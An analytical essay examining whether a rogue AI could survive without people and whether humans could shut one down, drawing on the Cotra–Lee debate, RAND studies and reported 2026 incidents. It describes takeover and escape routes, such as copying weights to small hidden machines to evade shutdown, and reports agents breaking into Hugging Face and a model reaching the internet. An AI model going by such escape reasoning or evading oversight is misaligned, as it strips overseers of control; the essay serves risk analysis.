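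The grid would fail sooner than many of its power stations. Supply must constantly match demand, so when one station stops, the others must make up the difference or risk shutting down too. Una guessed that blackouts would begin within four to six hours and that most of the United States and Canada would lose power within a day. Data centres usually have diesel generators, but often only enough fuel for a day or two.

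These are one engineer's guesses from the years after the 2003 blackout. Since then, coal's share of American electricity has fallen from about half to about a sixth, and wind and solar power, which needs no fuel deliveries, has grown. But the grid could run for a year without staff only if Una's estimate for it were wrong by a factor of hundreds.

An AI that had prepared could last much longer. Una also considered a slower disaster, in which operators had time to divide the grid into separate islands and cut off areas that no longer needed power. A nuclear station could then run for perhaps a year or more before it needed new fuel. A coal station could stretch its stock, normally enough for 45 to 60 days, to six months or more by reducing its output. A hydroelectric station could run until an essential part broke. An AI that expected to lose its human staff could arrange for a dam to supply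 a single data centre. The data centre would also need batteries, because AI servers' power draw can swing by more than half of their rated capacity within a second, according to the IEA.

An AI that killed everyone without warning might keep running for only a day, while one that had prepared could perhaps last for years. An AI trying to survive would also need far less electricity than the whole AI industry uses, since it could shut down all but a few copies of itself.

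### How long the chips would last

Chips fail much more slowly than an unattended grid does. Meta reported in 2024 that unexpected faults interrupted the training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 AI chips 419 times in 54 days. Faults in the chips themselves caused 148 of the interruptions, and faults in their attached memory caused another 72. Those 220 faults are equivalent to about 9 faults per 100 chips a year.

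If every such fault destroyed a chip and nobody replaced any, the share still working after *t* years would be

0.91 to the power of *t*

Half the chips would be left after about seven years and a tenth after about 24. Restarting or repairing a machine often clears a fault, so the chips might last longer. An AI could also keep some switched off as spares. But other parts of a data centre wear out too, such as pumps and fans, and the chips would have to shut down without cooling.

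New chips would be much harder to get. Making them starts with very pure quartz from specialised mines, which factories turn into thin silicon discs called wafers. Other factories, called fabs, etch circuits onto the wafers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. The IEA reports a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips use and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. The shortage arose even with people running the factories and the largest technology companies investing more than $400 billion in 2025.

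### Attackers the argument doesn't cover

The dependence argument applies only to an AI that protects itself, so it is irrelevant when a person chooses the target. A member of a cult like Aum Shinrikyo who used AI to help make a weapon wouldn't care whether the AI survived. The AI could be following instructions without any aims of its own.

It also doesn't cover an AI that fails to plan ahead. If an AI steered a real government the way GPT-5.2 played Payne's nuclear games under a deadline, it could help destroy the power stations it depended on without ever deciding to attack humanity.

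An AI might also accept running on very little power and hardware for a time if it expected to rebuild. If every human had died but one AI still had a solar panel, a working chip and a couple of robots, the robots could scavenge more chips from empty data centres and more panels from roofs. They could also build more robots from whatever they found. A rooftop solar system averages about a kilowatt over the year, roughly what one leading AI chip uses. The rebuilding could be slow, because panels can last for decades and no people would be left to interfere.

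Under this plan, the AI could survive the failure of the grid, but its equipment would still need repairs. Today's leading models need several chips working together, so the AI would have to be much more efficient than they are or connect many roofs. Its first robots would also have to be able to repair each other before they all broke. No current robot could reliably do this, but an AI that wrongly believed its robots could do it might still attack, and might kill everyone before breaking down itself.

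Even a careful AI that wanted to survive would need to spare only the people who kept it running. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), a debate in Asterisk magazine, Ajeya Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people. She works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Fifty million would be about 0.6 per cent of humanity, though those workers depend on many others for food, medicine and transport. Such an AI would have a good reason not to kill everyone now, but it could wait until it needed nobody.

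### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026 Cotra proposed the term "self-sufficient AI" for a set of AI systems, along with the chips, power supplies, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

The systems would first have to use robots to maintain the existing power lines, buildings and computers. They would then need to grow. They might start by making their programs more efficient, so that more copies could run on the same chips, but eventually they would need new mines, chip factories, data centres and power stations. To keep growing, they would have to find new materials when the old ones ran short and protect themselves from dangers such as solar storms, which can damage power grids.

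Whether an AI meets the definition depends on what people have built as well as how clever it is. If people still repaired the power stations, even a brilliant AI might shut down without them before it could build enough robots to do the work. Cotra doesn't expect this dependence to last long. She thinks companies would automate all chip production within a couple of years of AI becoming able to do it, because automation would be faster and cheaper.

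In a later essay in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the automation of an industry into three stages. Machines reach "adequacy" when they can produce some output without people, "parity" when the industry would lose more output without its machines than without its people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. Cotra thinks farming would lose well over 90 per cent of its output without machines but all of it without people, so farm machinery has not reached adequacy.

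To be self-sufficient, AI would need an industry that could at least replace parts as fast as they failed. If 9 per cent of chips failed each year, a million working chips would need 90,000 replacements annually, a tiny number by the standards of today's industry. An AI with no competitors could also use slow methods that companies reject as too expensive, such as drawing each chip's pattern with a beam of electrons.

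Cotra thinks AI could reach adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. She expects the resulting systems to learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. If so, to become self-sufficient, AI would mainly need to make enough robots and be put in charge of enough factories. Much of her forecast about mines and power stations therefore depends on her forecast about software.

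### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. In the debate, Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world take longer to spread than their early success suggests. Around 2020 he visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunches, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later the company had grown a lot, but its robots were still not everywhere. He knows of no major invention they still needed. Driverless taxis took years to go from handling 99 per cent of situations correctly to nearly all of them.

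Those examples show that a working prototype can be years away from common use. They are weaker evidence about the world Cotra expects, in which AI does the engineering. But even AIs that were better engineers than people would have to build factories and wait to see which parts wore out.

### Robot hands and how long they last

Cotra thinks robots are held back more by their brains than by their bodies. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors, can pick up an egg without crushing it, and heals when cut. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, summarised an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that engineers lack even the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train robots properly. Others reply that robots could use different senses, as driverless cars use lasers to make up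 for cameras that see less well than human eyes.

The latest evidence on dexterity favours Cotra. The Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the best robot hands now match or surpass the dexterity of a human hand. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI didn't design for physical work, can teach itself to paint a picture when connected to a robotic arm.

Lee has the stronger case on durability. Peng (2026), in *人形机器人的寿命短板* ("Humanoid robots' weak point is their lifespan"), quotes a manager at a robot company as saying that some of the hands it bought broke after lifting five-kilogram loads about 50 times. The manufacturer called this an extreme case and said its hands had survived up to a million movements in tests under load. An engineer at Geek+, which makes warehouse robots, said leading hands last for 300,000 to 500,000 grasps. A warehouse robot makes 8,000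 to 10,000 grasps a day, so it could wear out a hand in one or two months. Simple two-fingered grippers last well but can't handle as many kinds of object. Wang (2026), in *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof*, reports that competition has cut prices, but many-fingered hands have not been shown to do industrial work reliably at a competitive cost.

Humanoid robots also work slowly and cope badly with surprises. At a Chinese car-parts factory, they take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. They succeed more than 98 per cent of the time, but only after about 15,000 practice grasps, and they are not expected to take on welding or wiring for at least eight years. Asianet Newsable's *Humanoid Robots Put On 24-Hour Shift At China Convenience Store* describes a test in which six robots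 completed 1,730 tasks in a day. When a full rubbish bin blocked the cleaning robot's way, it left the shop and didn't return to its post. An AI running without people would have to correct such failures itself.

### How many robots there are

Companies shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, according to figures from the market research firm Counterpoint reported in ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) ("Global humanoid robot shipments pass 16,000 in the third quarter, driven by services"). Estimates for the first half of the year range from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) gives nearly 25,000 worldwide, more than five times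 as many as a year earlier.

Few of these humanoid robots do the work that keeps AI running. ITHome reported that most of this year's growth came from robots that greet, guide or serve people in places such as theme parks and shops, and that those in factories and warehouses were still mostly on trial. In the first half of 2026, manufacturing accounted for 13 per cent and warehousing and logistics for 5 per cent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Ordinary industrial robots, mostly arms fixed in place, are far more common. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) counted 5 million in operation in 2025, and factories installed more than 600,000 that year.

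Lee thinks that replacing people would take 100 million to a billion reliable humanoid robots, and that building them would take 10 to 20 years once a good enough prototype exists. Cotra replies that if production of good robots doubled every year, it would be sensible to forecast that it would keep doubling, as people do with solar panels. The market research firm Counterpoint Research expects companies to ship more than 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026. If shipments doubled every year from 50,000, they would reach about 51 million in 2036, bringing the total since the start of 2026 to just over 100 million. Cotra thinks millions of robots might be enough, and at that pace the total would pass 10 million in 2033. IDC (2026), another market research firm, expects somewhat slower growth, to about 510,000 a year by 2030, compared with 800,000 if shipments doubled annually.

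These totals assume that no robot wears out. If factories make *P* robots a year and each lasts *L* years, the number that they can keep working is

*P* × *L*

To keep 100 million robots working, factories would have to make 10 million a year if each robot lasted ten years, or 100 million a year if each lasted only one, which is more than the number of cars and lorries the world makes now. But Lee accepts that if an AI needed only a thousand robots, it could keep repairing or replacing them even if they broke down every week.

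Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest that he is wrong. That rise has begun, and prices are falling. The average price of a humanoid from Unitree, a leading Chinese maker, fell by 72 per cent between 2023 and 2025, the Hindustan Times reported. But Lee also wants to see robots that are cheap to repair, and the hands that wear out in a month or two suggest that current robots are not. The same article quotes the co-founder of a robotics laboratory who expects a robot that can assemble others like itself in less than two years. Assembly is only the last step, and someone or something would still have to make the motors, batteries and chips.

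### Knowledge inside the chip factories

Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong without them, and much of this knowledge exists only in their heads.

Cotra answers that AI companies would already have trained their systems on much of this knowledge, because automating the work would be profitable. She adds that an intelligent enough AI could work out the rest from textbooks and by trial and error, though it would do the job badly at first.

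Lee doubts that automating fabs would pay as well as she thinks. He expects that machines already do most of the routine work and that people mainly deal with unusual faults. If so, the knowledge that is hardest to replace would also appear least often in training data. Collier points out that a shortage of trained workers has slowed fab construction in the United States, which gives companies a strong reason to capture what the Taiwanese experts know. Samsung, which makes memory chips, plans to automate its factories fully or almost fully by 2030, according to Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026) ("Androids start their shift"), which cites Bloomberg. That supports Cotra's view of where companies are heading, but even an almost fully automated factory would eventually stop if the last few jobs went undone.

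### The length of the supply chain

A fab also depends on thousands of other businesses, many with less money and less reason to automate. Lee mentions mining, logging, climbing telephone poles and connecting cables in crawl spaces. He expects specialised robots to take over 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs and people to do the rest. That remaining work would be scattered around the world. If a fab needed a mineral from a mine in Chile, someone would have to be at that mine when the machinery jammed.

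Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill these gaps. Programmers once automated mental tasks such as arithmetic and chess one at a time, but language models then learned coding, conversation and essay writing together. Similarly, a robot trained on a wide range of physical jobs might be able to handle one it had never seen. But language models learned from an enormous amount of text that people had already written, and no comparable record exists of how people free jammed machinery.

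A self-sufficient AI might not need the parts of the human economy that make clothes, meals and films. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has summarised a paper arguing that machines could build a complete industry on the Moon within a few decades. The first of six generations of machines would make simple products such as water, crude metals and solar cells. Only the sixth would make all its electronics locally. If the paper is right, a complete industry could be far smaller than today's, but chips would still be the hardest part to make.

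Cotra wants someone to map every step of AI production and count the people each one needs. Without that count, nobody can say how far AI is from self-sufficiency, and her own figure of tens of millions of people is a guess. The number would matter long before it fell to zero, because if AI needed only a few thousand people, it might be able to coerce them or find enough who were willing to help.

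### Machines that copy themselves

Cotra also considers a route that would avoid most of this industry. A superintelligent AI might direct laboratory research that led to microscopic, bacteria-like machines that could copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. If these machines could also do the AI's computing, it would no longer need fabs, mines or robots with hands. She finds it hard to give this a very low probability, since bacteria show that tiny self-copying machines are physically possible and brains show that living tissue can think.

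Lee accepts that enough intelligent AIs would probably find a new technology eventually, but says it might take decades to develop. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, but engineers still can't build a machine that is as efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. Kraus's doubts about microscopic factories apply here too, and the AI would still depend on people while it experimented.

A similar dispute arose in chemistry long before today's AI. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2001 that no machine could build things atom by atom. He said its "fingers" would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat for the work and would stick to what they handled. Eric Drexler, the engineer who had popularised the idea, replied that living cells already build complicated molecules without fingers. Smalley answered that cells work in water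 and can't make steel or silicon crystals.

Cotra's bacteria-like machines would avoid Smalley's objection about fingers, but not his objection about materials. The machines could not simply make more of the silicon chips that AI runs on now, so the AI would have to move to computers that grow. Nobody knows how to design living tissue that could run an AI, and an AI trying to find out would need working laboratories until it succeeded.

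## Whether people could switch it off

The dependence argument relies on the AI to realise that it needs people and spare them. Other sceptics argue that, because an AI needs electricity, people could cut off its power if it became dangerous. This would also work against an AI that didn't plan ahead or care about surviving, which the dependence argument doesn't cover, but only if people acted in time.

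Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made this argument in 2016 when asked about AI causing human extinction. "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" he replied, adding that they would then turn the computers off. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes him and notes that by 2023 he had changed his mind and considered AI an existential risk, though he was more worried about malicious people than about a superintelligence.

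### What "just unplug it" assumes

For people to stop a dangerous AI by cutting its power, five things have to be true:

1. Somebody notices the danger while there is still time to act.
2. They can find the machines the AI is running on.
3. Somebody has the authority to turn those machines off, and uses it.
4. The cost of turning them off is bearable.
5. No other copy is running elsewhere.

Suppose each of the five has a 90 per cent chance of being true, given that the ones before it are. All five would be true only about 59 per cent of the time. The 90 per cent is invented, but the calculation shows that people could fail to switch the AI off even if every step would probably succeed. An AI trying to cause extinction would face a similar problem, because its plan would fail if any one of RAND's four conditions were missing. A shutdown that missed a few copies could still help, though, by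 leaving the AI with much less computing power.

The events of July 2026 partly answer Schmidt's question. People noticed that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, but the agents caught OpenAI's officials unawares, according to The Standard's *OpenAI slows AI model development after agent hacks Hugging Face during testing*. The company often ran several tests at once, which produced more data than its staff could easily keep up with. OpenAI has since reviewed its models' activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. This suggests that OpenAI missed many of these incidents when they happened.

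An attempt to kill millions of people would be much easier to notice than a break-in once the deaths began. But the preparations might be no easier to notice, and a shutdown would help most at that stage.

### Large data centres and small copies

The largest AI data centres would be easy to find. One that draws 946 megawatts uses about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces, so its owner can't hide it from the power company or satellites. Developers need such sites to train leading models, and an AI would need them, or a great many smaller ones, to run the hundreds of millions of copies that Karnofsky imagines. Engineers could therefore greatly reduce what an AI could do by cutting off the power to a few dozen sites.

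A single copy needs far less power. If a model runs on eight leading chips, each using about a kilowatt, the machine and its cooling might draw 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric shower. The 946-megawatt site could power about 95,000 such machines. Closing the site would stop all of them, but a machine in an ordinary office building could keep running without making the building's electricity bill look unusual.

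Copying the model would be quick. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 13 minutes. Companies already spread their models across data centres for ordinary business reasons. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) points out that Claude and ChatGPT run in several, so even their owners would have to act in more than one place to shut them down.

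A copy on one hidden machine would be much weaker than the original system. It could not train a successor or do the work of thousands of copies until it rented or stole more computers, and people could look for it while it tried. Controlling large data centres is therefore a good way to limit an AI's power, but it would not reliably get rid of an AI that had already spread.

### The pauses of 2026

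Companies stopped some of their own AI work several times in 2026. OpenAI paused its staff's access to a model built for long tasks because the model had failed in ways that earlier tests missed, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). On 7 August the company paused some work on Astra, its next model, because it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* called this one of the first times a developer had publicly held back a model over security.

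OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a broader slowdown after the break-in at Hugging Face. The company immediately stopped running its leading models in research that let them execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then checked each project before restarting it. It also halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer.

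Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

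These pauses are good evidence that a company can stop work on its own computers and will accept some loss to do so. OpenAI said its tighter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. During the September pause, OpenAI had AI agents attack its defences. The agents found ways to reach the live internet, and OpenAI then closed those routes.

But pausing training is different from switching a model off, because existing versions can keep running. OpenAI came closest to a real shutdown when it stopped running models in some of its research. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in August the company continued smaller training runs, other research and its products for customers. A company that can delay a new model for two weeks might hesitate much longer before withdrawing one that hospitals, banks and its own engineers use every day.

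In every case, the company knew which machines to stop and already controlled them. The pauses are therefore no evidence that anyone could stop an AI that had copied itself onto other people's computers.

They didn't bind competitors either. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown in August with Meta's acceleration. A government could order every company in its territory to stop, but it would need the legal power and the will to use it. For RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, 24 American experts assessed 11 kinds of legal and policy measure against AI catastrophes in early 2025. They weren't optimistic about most of the measures, and grew more sceptical over three rounds of questions. The findings suggested that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term. The experts answered before the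 incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

### RAND's three last resorts

Cutting the power to a few buildings would not stop an AI that had already spread around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do in that case. He assumes that the AI threatens human well-being and the survival of the American government, and that there is no time for long negotiations with other countries. He looks only at measures with worldwide effect that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice. He told Vox that people often propose extreme responses without asking whether they would work or would cause as many problems as they solved.

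One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space and use the electromagnetic pulse to destroy the electronics that the AI runs on. The fastest part of the pulse can reach about 50,000 volts per metre. Across a one-centimetre antenna, that produces

50,000 volts per metre × 0.01 metres = 500 volts,

which could be enough to ruin small components connected to it. But a windowless building with metal walls would reduce the field to about a tenth, which would also reduce the voltage to about 50. Large computing centres may be especially well shielded by their design, so the pulse might do the least damage where the attackers most wanted it. Each explosion would have a strong effect over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer calculates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with time between them for the atmosphere to recover.

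The pulse could easily do more harm to people than to the AI. Power grids are more exposed than computers inside buildings because long wires pick up more of the pulse. The attack could cause a long blackout, which might kill tens of millions of people. It could also destroy the communications that survivors needed to fight what was left of the AI. Other nuclear powers might mistake the attack for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be a viable option.

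Another option is to shut down the internet so that the AI could not copy itself to new machines or coordinate its existing copies. The internet has no master switch, so Vermeer considers stopping the main networks from directing traffic, disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting the places where networks meet.

The United States has the most influence over the internet's directory, which translates names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters there. But other computers keep their own copies of the directory, so most look-ups would continue to work for about a day if those servers were shut down. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly. Physical disconnection would be more robust, but Vermeer thinks it would be impossible to complete in any useful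 time. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links.

Shutting down the internet would also disrupt banking, emergency services, traffic control, military operations and the control systems of other infrastructure. Even if the shutdown contained the AI, people would still have to find and remove every copy, and organise the search without the internet.

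The last option is to fight the AI with specialised AI. Vermeer describes two speculative designs. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. The hunter would have an advantage because people could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered machines.

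These tools would do less damage than a pulse or an internet shutdown if they worked as intended, but they could also get out of control. Vermin that spread well would be hard to remove afterwards. A built-in off switch would help, but the rogue AI might find and use it. The hunter has a similar problem, because if people restricted it enough to control it, it might be too weak to beat an unrestricted opponent.

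Vermeer considers specialised AI more promising than the other two options, but says none of the three is likely to be reliable. He recommends preparing responses with other countries and, above all, preventing such a crisis, because there may be no good way to end one.

His verdict covers only part of the question of whether people could switch off an AI. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to data centres, which he says would probably be better wherever people could identify the targets. He also assumed that the AI was already spreading worldwide, which excludes the situation in which a shutdown is easiest. His paper therefore gives a strong reason not to wait until the last moment, but little evidence about how well an early, coordinated shutdown would work.

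### The Robot Insurgency exercise

A government with a workable off switch would still have to decide when to use it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which people practised that decision. RAND ran the exercise four times from the spring of 2025, each time with a different group. The players took the roles of senior American officials who advise the president on national security. Current and former government principals and staff filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and other organisations filled the rest.

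The scenario, called Robot Insurgency, had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Similar attacks were happening abroad, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, investigators had established that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories, for unknown reasons.

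Players wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed in the first turn. If China had done it, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they thought the United States would need China's help immediately to lock down networks. The government could not prepare to fight China and work closely with it at the same time, so it could lose the partner it needed most if it guessed wrong. But players identified some steps that made sense whoever was to blame, including isolating data centres the attackers might have compromised.

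In all four runs, players questioned whether the United States could shut down vulnerable machines on a wide scale. They didn't know which machines were most at risk and asked for a list of what to unplug first. Many belonged to private companies, and some came from foreign manufacturers, so the government would need their cooperation. Players were also unsure how much harm their emergency measures would do to the public.

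Two of the groups discussed what to tell the public, but neither settled what civilians should do. Some players thought the threat might justify asking people to destroy machines that could be dangerous. Others objected that crowds might wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

The exercise can't show how likely such a crisis is, or whether a shutdown would have stopped it. RAND wrote both turns beforehand, so the agents had spread by the second turn regardless of what the players recommended in the first. Vermeer also helped to write both the report on the exercise and the paper on last resorts, so the two are not independent. The exercise is better evidence about decision-making. Its players had relevant experience and were told that a dangerous attack was under way, but they could not agree on a response until they knew who was behind it, and they had no list of what to switch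 off.

### Checkpoints before and after superintelligence

Some sceptics think people would have many earlier chances to intervene. Swoboda and colleagues call this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument and piece it together from several writers. The psychologist Steven Pinker put it most simply, writing that the way to deal with a malevolent, tamper-proof doomsday computer is "don't build one". In 2023, the AI researcher Blake Richards and three co-authors argued that an AI could not take over without a fully automated economy, and that people could reconsider at each of the many steps towards one.

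Swoboda and colleagues list five checkpoints:

- People decide whether to build a superintelligence at all.
- They decide whether to give up control of the resources it needs.
- They decide whether to automate the whole economy.
- They decide whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction.
- They can shut it down if it becomes a threat.

The argument concludes that people can prevent an existential catastrophe by making the right decision at one or more of these points.

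Swoboda and colleagues consider every checkpoint after the first weak, because a superintelligence would already exist by then. Following Nick Bostrom, they define a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. Such a system could earn money, persuade people and break into networks, so it might not need anyone's permission to obtain resources or weapons. It could also have copied itself to many places before anyone tried to shut it down. Services such as power grids might depend on it by then, in which case a shutdown would be very disruptive.

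That reasoning depends on the AI being a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not, and OpenAI regained control of them. It would help to keep weapons away from systems like those, and from more capable ones that still make mistakes, and to be able to cut their power. People may have years in which the later checkpoints still work if AI improves gradually, but almost no time if it improves very quickly.

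Swoboda and colleagues think the most promising checkpoint is the decision whether to build a superintelligence, but they see two problems. First, developers might not recognise that they were about to build something dangerous. Models have gained abilities that nobody predicted, and researchers still understand little about how models work. Second, companies would have to cooperate even though each stood to profit by going ahead. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models, and no leading laboratory joined it.

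The pauses of 2026 make the recognition problem look less severe. OpenAI held back Astra on 7 August without proof that it was dangerous, because the company could not rule out that it was. A developer that applied this rule consistently would not need to predict exactly what its next model could do. The cooperation problem remains, because OpenAI's pauses were short, the company chose their length itself, and it released Astra in September.

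## Permanent loss of human control without mass death

To cause extinction, an AI would have to reach even the most isolated villages and then keep its own power stations running without human workers. It could permanently disempower humanity without doing either, because people could keep running the power stations for wages after losing control over the world's future.

The lack of a body also matters less. A system that decides on loans, drafts laws and assigns police patrols needs no robots as long as employees and officials carry out its decisions. Its dependence on human-run electricity still matters, because the people who run power stations can threaten to cut the supply.

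### How institutions could stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how people could lose control without any AI setting out to take it. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so one that neglects people too badly eventually fails. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

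Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American economic output, and about 60 per cent of output pays for labour. Workers spend what they earn, and their spending influences what companies produce. If AI did the work more cheaply, much less of that money would reach workers. Companies that insisted on human decisions would lose business to rivals that didn't, and young people would have less reason to train for jobs that AI might soon do. Workers displaced by earlier inventions eventually found new roles, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that this time the displacement could be permanent because AI could do so many kinds of work.

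The early years might look reassuring. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. People could even stay rich while losing influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Suppose human spending starts at 70 per cent of the economy and grows tenfold while the economy grows a thousandfold. Its share would then be

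70 per cent × 10 ÷ 1,000 = 0.7 per cent.

These growth figures are invented, but they show how people could become ten times richer while their spending guided less than a hundredth of economic activity. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and people could struggle to afford food even though the economy looked rich.

Culture has depended on people to spread every idea, so a belief that destroyed the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, endorses this point because culture has so far had to keep people productive and therefore alive. If AI systems wrote, recommended and read most of what circulated, a harmful idea could outlast the people it harmed.

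Kulveit and colleagues give a minor early example. In 2023 a moody and sometimes hostile character calling itself Sydney emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Users' posts about it spread widely and became training data for later models, some of which would imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with AI for a more personal kind of disempowerment, in which people come to misperceive reality or act against their own values. It distinguishes this from the permanent exclusion of people from the economy and culture that Kulveit and colleagues describe, so evidence that chatbots mislead some users does little to show whether society is losing control.

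States have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Kulveit and colleagues think this need helped spread schooling and voting rights, including in South Korea and Taiwan, which became democracies after decades of autocracy. A government funded by taxes on AI companies that kept order with AI surveillance and weapons would need its citizens much less. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that are funded by oil revenue and can ignore most of their people.

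*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison but overstates it by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have used oil money to provide for citizens while giving them little political say. Norway also has great oil wealth, but it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. So the source of a government's money doesn't determine how it treats its people, and institutions that exist before the money arrives may survive it. This supports the paper's proposal to tax AI early, while governments still have a reason to look after their citizens.

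Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one of these systems to correct another can move the problem instead of solving it. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend less on the market and more on the government. Companies that profited from AI could also spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Kulveit and colleagues suggest remedies, such as limits on what AI may own, but expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

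### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive catastrophes from slower, accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing the world's resources. An accumulative one begins with many smaller harms from different AI systems. Each harm leaves society less able to cope with the next, until a shock causes a collapse from which people can't recover.

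Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent own more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments are too occupied with domestic crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

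Both scenarios unfold gradually, but Kasirzadeh's ends in a violent collapse in which a great many people would presumably die. In the scenario from Kulveit and colleagues, people could lose control of the economy without a final shock, perhaps even while it is booming. Evidence that societies recover well from blackouts therefore counts much more against Kasirzadeh's scenario than against theirs.

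Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without permanent damage to humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. That explains why a collapse could spread so far, but not why the survivors could never rebuild, and most economies were growing again within a year or two of the first lockdowns. Her scenario is therefore more convincing as a route to a global catastrophe than to an irreversible one.

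### Workers with cameras and earpieces

Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which AI still needs people to do physical work. Cotra describes people doing unskilled work while wearing head cameras and earpieces through which an AI directs them. Lee agrees that an AI could run a whole society this way and make all the high-level decisions if the workers were willing. He thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost.

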